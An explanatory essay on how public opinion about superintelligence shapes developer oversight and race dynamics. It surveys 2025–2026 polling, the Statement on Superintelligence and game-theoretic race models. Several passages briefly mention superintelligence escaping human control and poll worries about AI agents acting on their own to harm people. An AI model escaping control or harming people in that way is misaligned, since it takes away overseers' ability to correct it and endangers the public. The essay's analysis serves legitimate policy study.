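# How public awareness of superintelligence affects oversight, safety and racing among AI developers

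## What do public climate and race dynamics mean, and how could one affect the other?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. How much care they take depends partly on engineering and partly on their customers, the researchers who agree to work for them, the officials who can inspect or forbid what they do, and the rivals who might overtake them. What these people believe about superintelligence could therefore change how closely outsiders watch the companies, how much the companies give up for safety, and how hard they race. People disagree mostly about the direction of these effects. Some think a public that understands superintelligence will insist on caution, while others think that the more people grasp what it could do, the more of them will want to own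 the first one.

### Superintelligence and the organisations building it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and able to bring revolutionary advances across much of the economy. In the paper's scenario, cheap machines can do almost all human work, including scientific research, and early versions may quickly build better ones. A system that beats every mathematician at proving theorems would not qualify if people still outdid it at running a laboratory or a company.

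A developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level. It may never build superintelligence, but its systems are advanced enough that its choices about speed and safety matter.

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, much looser meaning in the United States. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A week earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was taking over an existing term of art. As Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) explains, the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, and it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal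 definitions stay as they are for now. The new usage makes public opinion harder to interpret, because an American who tells a pollster that she has heard of super intelligence may be thinking of the chatbot on her phone.

### The four parts of public climate

Public climate is the overall state of awareness, concern and policy support about superintelligence among the public and other stakeholders. Stakeholders are the groups whose attitudes can affect developers: voters, users, employees, researchers, investors, journalists and officials. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership also count future generations as stakeholders in their report on a 2017 workshop in Tokyo about AI races. Future generations have a great deal at stake, but they are not part of the public climate because developers cannot lose them as customers or recruits.

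The public climate has four parts, which can change independently. Awareness is whether people have heard of superintelligence and have some idea what it is. Concern is whether they think it could go badly. Policy support is whether they back a particular measure, such as a licence for large projects or an international ban. Salience is how much the issue affects their votes, purchases, work and other decisions, as opposed to what they say when asked about it.

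Public awareness of superintelligence does not always lead to worry, support for strict rules, or votes based on the issue. A film can make millions of people aware of superintelligence without worrying many of them. A worried person can still oppose a ban, perhaps because she expects other countries to ignore it. And a voter can favour strict rules in every survey but choose a candidate based on taxes, so the candidate learns that supporting strict rules wins few votes.

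Which part of the public climate matters depends on who holds the attitude and what they can do about it. Legislators have little reason to act on an opinion that won't lose anyone a seat, so a law probably needs policy support on an issue that is salient to voters. Developers recruit from a much smaller group, so strong concern among a few specialists could hurt recruiting even if the general public had never heard of superintelligence. For an investor deciding whether to fund a new rival, awareness alone may be enough.

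### Race dynamics

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster or take more risk because rivals may get there first. Bostrom and colleagues name three ways this can reduce safety. Developers may invest less in safety research. They may refuse to take the time to install and test control methods. They may also be less able to use methods that need a lot of computing power or make the AI perform worse.

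A race need not eliminate safety precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that the winner has to live with the result, so a developer that spent nothing on safety could be racing for a world worth nothing. Such a developer would often do better to accept a lower chance of winning something valuable. In many models, competition therefore leaves some safety in place, but less than one would want. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman have modeled this trade-off mathematically.

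A race doesn't require bad motives either. Rosa and colleagues observe that developers may hurry to help humanity, to dominate an economy, or just to keep their development costs down. Scholars call a similar pattern among states a race to the bottom. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) traces it to competition combined with externalities, meaning harms that fall partly on others besides the risk-taker.

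Many developers moving fast does not prove that they are in a race. A post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts compares this to a tournament where people play chess all day but every prize goes to the best checkers player. It is not a chess tournament, and the chess players have chosen a bad strategy. Similarly, a developer can hurry when hurrying is not in its own interest. Its belief that it must win still does damage, because the developer can use that belief to excuse serious harm to other people and a failure even to try to coordinate. Public climate can therefore affect race dynamics even if it does not change the real payoffs of building superintelligence first, because it can change what developers and governments think those payoffs are.

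### Where the question came from

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed how beliefs about superintelligence could affect monitoring, which is the observation of developers by outsiders, such as governments, auditors and journalists, who can report or act on what they find. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes the passage at length. Bostrom supposed that intelligence agencies were paying little attention to AI projects because hardly anyone expected superintelligence soon. If prestigious scientists came to think it was close, the agencies would probably start watching. Governments could then nationalise any project that made enough progress, and if political elites took the risk seriously, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work.

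Carrigan, an academic at the University of Manchester, finds Bostrom's sequence politically naive, partly because it assumes that technology firms are not already part of the national security infrastructure. The sequence also leaves out the general public. In it, the state acts on what scientists and elites believe, which leaves open whether wider public opinion would make any difference.

Bostrom's answer to the race was collaboration between projects, which he expected to increase safety and slow progress, among other benefits. The policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) that collaboration was critical, but complained that Bostrom's book did not show how to bring it about in a competitive market.

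In a paper they began in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn turned to public policy and asked what people of many different political outlooks should want from governance if superintelligence were coming. One of their answers was that conditions should encourage developers to use the best available safety techniques and proceed carefully. They left concrete policies to further work. A favourable public climate is one thing that might create these conditions.

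### Awareness of power and awareness of danger

In Bostrom's passage on monitoring, a government that sees a project succeeding may take it over, presumably because it wants what the project is about to produce. A government that has come to fear the technology may instead restrict it or shut it down. Awareness of superintelligence's power is therefore a reason to race, while awareness of its danger is a reason for care. Bostrom and colleagues also list safety and speedy progress towards the benefits as separate aims.

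Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that on 4 December 2026 Trump praised the new name as more accurate, then added, "Sometimes it might be too super." The same remark could make a listener want the technology sooner or want someone to oversee it.

Fear of superintelligence does not always lead people to favour caution, because it matters what they are afraid of. People who fear that a superintelligence would escape control no matter who built it have no reason to want their own side to hurry, but hurrying looks like self-defence to those who fear that an enemy will have it first. The essay *Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear planner, on the Manhattan Project scientists, who believed that they were racing Hitler to the atomic bomb. They were wrong, but the belief still drove them on. A survey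 that finds most people "worried about superintelligence" therefore doesn't show whether they fear the machine itself or a rival who owns it, and those two fears could lead to opposite policies.

### The routes from climate to outcome

Opinion can reach developers by four main routes.

- Reputation and recruitment. Customers, researchers and investors may prefer developers that they regard as careful. Brundage suggested, in comments that *Superintelligence 28* reprints, that if many AI researchers care about safety, or if consumers reward ethical companies, the better firms might invest a lot in safety out of self-interest. This should push towards care, provided that outsiders can tell a careful developer from one that only advertises care.
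- Monitoring. Attention should bring more watchers, who make carelessness harder to hide. This too should push towards care, unless the watcher is a government that wants to take over the leading project and win with it.
- Law. Rules can bind every developer in a country at once, so that none falls behind its domestic rivals by complying. The expected push is towards care at home, while developers abroad stay free. Rosa and colleagues add a caution about overshooting: if rules set unacceptable conditions, developers may ignore them and risk the penalties, much as total bans on alcohol can drive the trade underground.
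- Entry of new competitors. Awareness of power can attract companies and governments that had stayed out. This should push towards racing, since a larger pool of competitors, as Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues, finds it harder to coordinate.

In theory, most of these routes favour restraint, but they may differ in strength and probably work at different speeds. Bostrom and colleagues note that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to put in place. An investor can decide to back a new company much faster. A burst of publicity could therefore attract rivals well before it leads to any rules, even if the rules would have the larger effect in the end.

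### How developers and officials shape the climate

Developers also influence the public climate they work in, because they talk to the public a great deal. Giella mentions essays on social media by technology executives. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. By contrast, Rosa and colleagues, whose company GoodAI was pursuing general AI, asked people in 2017 to avoid "fearmongering" because it could lead to overregulation. All of them may have been sincere, but they also had a stake in any rules that followed.

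Officials do the same from a stronger position. In an account carried by Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Politico describes the September order as an effort to rebrand AI amid calls to rein in its development. The choice of words can also affect the race directly. According to *ai race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, public leaders and intellectuals may create a hazard just by describing AI development as a winner-take-all contest.

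This two-way influence makes cause and effect hard to separate. Suppose a developer slows down in a country where people are worried. The worry may have caused the slowdown, or the developer may have wanted a slower pace all along and spent the previous year warning the public. To tell these apart, one has to know whether the public's worry or the developer's wish to slow down came first, and whether developers that never joined in the warnings also slowed down.

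## What do the public and the people closest to AI think about superintelligence?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and large majorities support safety rules for the companies that build it, but few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. AI researchers are more hopeful than the public, although many see a real chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction.

### American opinion in September 2026

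The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so Republicans may be close to evenly divided.

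Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Americans therefore seem to care more about control than about winning a race. But respondents could call every goal important, so their answers don't show which goal they would give up if two conflicted.

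Other polls from the same month distinguish between slowing AI development and stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but there was also optimism about scientific advances. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what US companies should do. Forty-seven percent chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Although 77% therefore favored some restraint, a campaign for a halt would start with the support of less than a third of the public. A larger share, 86%, would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

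Few polls name superintelligence, but a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette did. It described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The definition probably kept Trump's looser use of the term in the same weeks from affecting these answers.

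About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The 73% may not all support restraint, since fear of an enemy's AI can be a reason to develop AI faster.

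### How opinion has moved since 2023

A single poll can't show whether progress in AI has changed people's minds, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. Pew and Gallup each have a useful series. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, a question Gallup asked with Bentley University.

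| Share of US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | – | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Pew's figure jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It then stayed flat for three years while the technology improved enormously. Gallup's figure fell and then recovered. Neither series suggests that the public grows more alarmed with each new model. Young adults are the exception, but their growing worry may have more to do with work than with superintelligence. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

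Concern about extinction fell within two years of the first wave of publicity about it, although general unease about AI did not. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In another YouGov (2023) survey that November, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs reports that it was down to 36% by the end of 2024, but YouGov found it rising again in 2025.

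The alarm of September 2026 also seems to have barely changed the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63% in February. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those with an opinion, about three-quarters said too quickly, more than the 64% that AP-NORC found in September. The two questions differ too much to conclude that the share fell, but there is no sign that it rose sharply.

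### A growing gap between the parties

In a YouGov (2026) poll from the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. This 5-point gap was much smaller than the 22 points that Labow reports for September. Part of the difference may come from the two pollsters' methods, but other polling also suggests a growing divide. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

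Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes another reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely changed, so the total alone doesn't show the shift.

Voters may be taking their views on AI from their leaders. Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain, and Republicans who trust him have a reason to worry less. Democrats may also have become warier of AI because a Republican administration now oversees it.

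So far, Democrats and Republicans differ mostly in how they feel about AI, rather than in whether they want it regulated. The Rutgers survey found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favour strict regulation. In discussing its 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center quotes political scientist Matt Levendusky, who called the relative lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking". It is hard to predict whether that agreement will last, since party leaders have only recently begun to argue seriously about AI.

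### Researchers, employees, investors and lawmakers

AI researchers are far less united than the public about how fast AI should advance. Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that safety research deserved higher priority.

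These answers are consistent, because a researcher can expect things to go well and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. Most people would not accept that risk on an aeroplane. The survey dates from 2023, and researchers' opinions may have changed a lot since.

In 2024, Pew asked AI experts and the public whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI. Among 1,013 experts in the United States, 47% were more excited and 15% were more concerned. Among the public that August, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that government regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far. This suggests that public support for oversight would probably not disappear if people knew more about AI.

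Employees of AI developers are difficult to survey because they have jobs, and often shares, to protect. The nearest available group is much broader: people who have ever worked in the technology industry. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would cause the end of the human race. Of those who had worked in the industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. Working in technology does not seem to make people much less concerned about this risk, but most of these people have probably never worked for an AI developer.

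Tech.co, which published Mousicos, also ran the headline "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety". If something like this is true of the leading developers, their staff could be far more worried than they appear. An employee may stay quiet because she is content or because she is afraid of her manager. This matters for recruitment and retention, because a developer that hears no complaints may not realise it is about to lose people.

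Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of companies developing the most advanced models have publicly called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reads a Politico poll as showing that most Americans accept those leaders' warnings that AI could destroy humanity. People may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, and they may also have reached the same conclusion on their own.

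Few surveys of investors or lawmakers about superintelligence have been published, and it is hard to infer their beliefs from their behaviour. An investor who buys shares in a developer presumably expects a return, but she may also think that the technology is very dangerous and that the project would go ahead without her money. A lawmaker's vote reflects her party and her constituents as well as her own opinion. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI, which gives each possible overseer an excuse to wait for the others. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry itself to do it, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

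### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to remain in force until there is

1. broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and
2. strong public buy-in.

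The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The list shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses political lines, but the number of signatures is a better measure of how well the organisers recruited than of how common the view is.

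The institute also published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In the firm's 2026 survey, 58% opposed superintelligence. The lower figure does not show that opposition has fallen, because the 64% includes people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe, and the 2026 question did not mention proof.

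Judging by the 2023 survey of researchers, the Statement's first condition was far from being met. Critics could fairly object that scientists may never agree, which would make the conditional prohibition permanent. Supporters could answer that expert disagreement about whether a technology will kill everyone is a good reason not to build it yet.

The second condition is more unusual because it gives the public a veto. Public opinion, now one of several influences on developers, would in effect become part of the legal test. But the Statement does not specify how much support would count as strong or who would measure it. Any government that adopted the condition would need a better way to measure support than the current polls.

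### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in wording can move the results a great deal. All three of these figures come from 2026:

- 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac).
- 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race (YouGov).
- 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

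People who tell a pollster they are "concerned" about extinction may think it is likely, or may think it is unlikely but would be terrible. Earlier questions may also have made people more worried in YouGov's April 2023 poll, where the 46% figure came from the last of three questions. When YouGov followed up that month by asking about other threats, at least four of them concerned more people than AI did.

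Questions about speed have a different weakness, because their wording can make fast development unappealing. In a poll that Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes, 77% wanted companies to take their time and avoid errors, even if that delayed breakthroughs, but the only alternative was to develop AI quickly and make mistakes. The Fox News poll included a better reason for speed, which was staying ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 voters still preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in 10 preferred rapid development. That is better evidence that Americans don't want a race. Even so, respondents did not have to imagine that caution would actually let China win, so the poll doesn't show whether they would still prefer it in that case.

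Sponsors with a stake in the results can choose wording that helps them. The campaign group Demand Progress published Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), in which 63% agreed that AI could soon be used in dangerous ways. The question listed weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples, which gave respondents reasons to agree. The Future of Life Institute had a similar interest in its own poll. But the majorities for regulation do not depend on such sponsors. Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found 86% support for independent safety standards, and its question mentioned slower development as a drawback.

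Many respondents also know little about AI. Gallup found that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, but the Rutgers researchers found a gap between what people know and what they think they know. Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of awareness of superintelligence, since someone can use a chatbot every day without having considered what a much more capable system might do.

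Greater familiarity with AI would not necessarily make people less worried. An early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 46% of people who did not use AI viewed it negatively, compared with 34% of heavy users. But in the 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of the public as a whole. Perhaps using AI makes people like it more, while reading about it makes them more afraid. The groups being compared also differ in other ways, so neither poll shows what would happen if the public learned more.

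The biggest obstacle to public opinion restraining developers is that few voters treat AI as a priority. Jain reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, run by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even among the 27% who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, the share was only about 7%.

The headline's "don't care" is too strong. Voters could choose only two issues, so someone may care a good deal about AI but put the cost of living and health care first, or may think that her vote can't affect AI. The poll was also taken before the September warnings and before AI became a campaign topic in the midterm elections, so AI may matter more to voters now. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once people feel the effects in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little hint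 of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that the equivalent event for AI would be a crisis.

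## How does a race reduce safety, and which of its causes can public attitudes change?

Even if superintelligence became a priority for voters, customers or developers' own staff, developers would take more care only if this pressure changed what leads them to take risks. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of these causes, and many later models of AI races build on it or were built to challenge it.

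### Teams that trade safety for speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4.

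The winner then switches on its AI. With probability s the AI works, and otherwise it causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels make no difference to the danger, because only the winner's AI gets built. Each team puts these values on the possible outcomes:

- 1 if its own AI succeeds
- 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

Enmity (e) is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster.

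Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A safety level can change a score by at most 1, so if µ is large, the most capable team will usually win even if it is careful. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so the most reckless one wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When µ is almost 0, no team takes any precautions in the only equilibrium.

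### How much safety a lead can buy

Imagine two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − D. The rival has two options:

- If it undercuts the leader, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost s − D. This is worth about s − D to the rival.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival values that success at 1 − e. This is worth (1 − e)s.

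Undercutting is worthwhile only if s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it sets its safety level at D/e. If D/e is more than 1, it can choose complete safety.

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, arrive at it too, as a special case of a model that also allows for luck. With a lead of D = 0.2, it gives these results:

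| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In this calculation, the rival's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, because the leader has to make sure that the rival would rather lose than cut its own safety further. The model gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation implies that becoming friendlier towards its rival doesn't let the leader be safer unless the rival also minds losing less.

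### Competitors, enmity and information

The paper compares three states of knowledge: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or all teams know everybody's. A developer that knows exactly what resources it has may still not know its own capability, because it may have no idea how hard the problem is.

With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is

- µ/(en) if the teams know nothing
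- x/(en − e + 1) for a team that knows only its own capability, x
- D/e for the winner if the teams know everything, where D is the gap between the top two.

In each case the safety level stops rising at 1. When µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
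| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Teams then take risks only when they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If µ = 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

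Knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race more dangerous, because even two very strong teams will skimp on safety if they know they are close. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team will be careful, and a disaster is likely only when every team is weak. But when enmity and µ are both low, knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race safer. With two teams and both parameters at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

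Emery-Xu and colleagues find this danger of openness only in highly decisive races, where a small advantage almost guarantees victory. In less decisive races, openness improves safety overall, mainly because teams that discover they are far behind stop gambling. Their historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed the United States was far behind. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented part of that build-up.

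The information in these models is about who is ahead, so their results are not a reason to keep people ignorant of the dangers of superintelligence. They are a better reason to worry about published rankings of AI models, which show close rivals exactly how close they are.

### Where public attitudes enter the race

Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change how much capability matters, which the technology largely determines, or what teams know. They are more hopeful that trust, shared discoveries and joint projects could reduce enmity.

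Enmity also depends on how people feel about disaster, though the paper's scale hides this. Because the paper fixes a team's own success at 1 and disaster at 0, enmity is really a ratio. It is the loss from a rival succeeding instead of oneself, divided by the loss from a disaster instead of one's own success. Changing the values that a developer puts on these outcomes therefore changes how safe the leader can afford to be. In this illustration, both teams hold the same values and the leader is again ahead by 0.2:

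| What the teams believe | Own success | Rival's success | Disaster | Enmity | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A disaster would be much worse | 100 | 60 | −100 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A rival's success would be terrible | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Winning is worth twice as much | 200 | 60 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.29 |

Fear of disaster makes the race safer, but fear of the rival and excitement about the prize make it more dangerous. If publicity convinced developers both that a disaster would be much worse and that winning was worth twice as much, enmity would be about 0.47 and the leader's safety level 0.43. The race would then be slightly more dangerous than before the publicity.

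Emery-Xu and colleagues reach compatible results in their own model, where expected safety rises or stays the same as the average harm from a disaster increases. They trace enmity to existing hostility and to the size of the advantage that the technology would bring, so a country can have a strong reason to race against a rival it doesn't particularly dislike.

The people who run AI developers hold all of these values. Public worry can change them through persuasion, or through penalties for taking risks, such as fines and boycotts. The penalties probably have to come before a disaster, because nobody can fine or boycott a company after one that kills everyone.

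Public attitudes could affect the other parts of the model in both directions too:

| Part of the model | How attitudes could lower the risk | How attitudes could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | Worried investors and recruits avoid new developers, or voters support limits on entry | Investors and governments that grasp the power of superintelligence start new projects |
| Size of the lead | Staff and customers move to a leader they regard as careful | Staff and customers move to a laggard, or the public demands open code that helps laggards catch up |
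| Reward for taking risks | Customers and inspectors punish skimping | Users and investors reward whoever releases a product first |
| Knowledge of rivals | Disclosure shows distant laggards that they can't win | Disclosure shows close rivals that slightly less safety would win |
| Belief that a small lead will decide the race | Sober reporting makes victory look uncertain | Hype makes rapid success look certain |

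Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded excitement about rapid, certain progress may raise the risk unnecessarily. By late 2026, progress really was rapid, so correcting exaggerations would do less to reduce that risk. Models in which users and journalists directly reward safe developers give the public a larger role.

### Losing the option to pause

A lead gives a developer time to work on safety. Bostrom supposes that a control method needs six more months of work after the rest of an AI is finished, since some methods might be impossible to invent or install earlier. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken if it did the work, possibly by a less careful developer.

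A close race also removes the option of accepting a weaker but safer AI. If a safe system ran a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it without being overtaken. It might not need the slower system for long, since better control methods could remove the speed difference. But if many competitors are close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

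Public concern can come too late to have much effect on a single company. Even if its staff and customers all want a pause, the company may be able to pause only by giving up its lead. A cautious public would have to influence the company's rivals as well.

A larger lead isn't always safer, however. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But related work by the same researchers, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, finds that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A laggard with little to lose may use the technology despite the danger. For such cases, *The IAEA Solution* proposes that the laggard give up one dangerous technology and the leader share other discoveries in return. Depending on the size of the gap, both sides may have enough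 reason to keep to the deal without enforcement.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would probably take time and resources away from safety research and encourage secrecy, making public debate about the risks harder. The public would then know little about the leading projects when its opinion could matter most.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

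*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, reports that students who grasp the danger often ask, "Why are we still building this?" The usual answer is that if we don't build it, somebody else will. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that opposes this reasoning, lays it out as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This table shows one country's payoffs in such a game, using illustrative numbers:

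| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 12 | 1 |

Racing pays more in both columns. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 10 each by holding back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that countries which understood superintelligence would be playing a different game. They accept the usual reason for racing, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack the project before it was finished. It would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and even a controllable one could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Racing alone is therefore worth much less than it seems, and the payoffs become a trust dilemma:

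| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Only one number has changed, from 12 to 2, but now the best response to a rival that holds back is to hold back too. The numbers in this second table come from Katzke and Futerman. The table in their paper makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, holding back would be the best choice even against a rival that raced.

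Both countries may still race in a trust dilemma, because each should race if it expects the other to. If the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. The countries therefore need less trust in each other when both think racing is more dangerous.

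Both countries have to hold this belief. If only one is worried, its rival still faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race, so the worried country will race too. Each side must also know that the other is worried. Public debate could help with this, since a government can read another country's newspapers more easily than its secret assessments, although governments can also fake concern.

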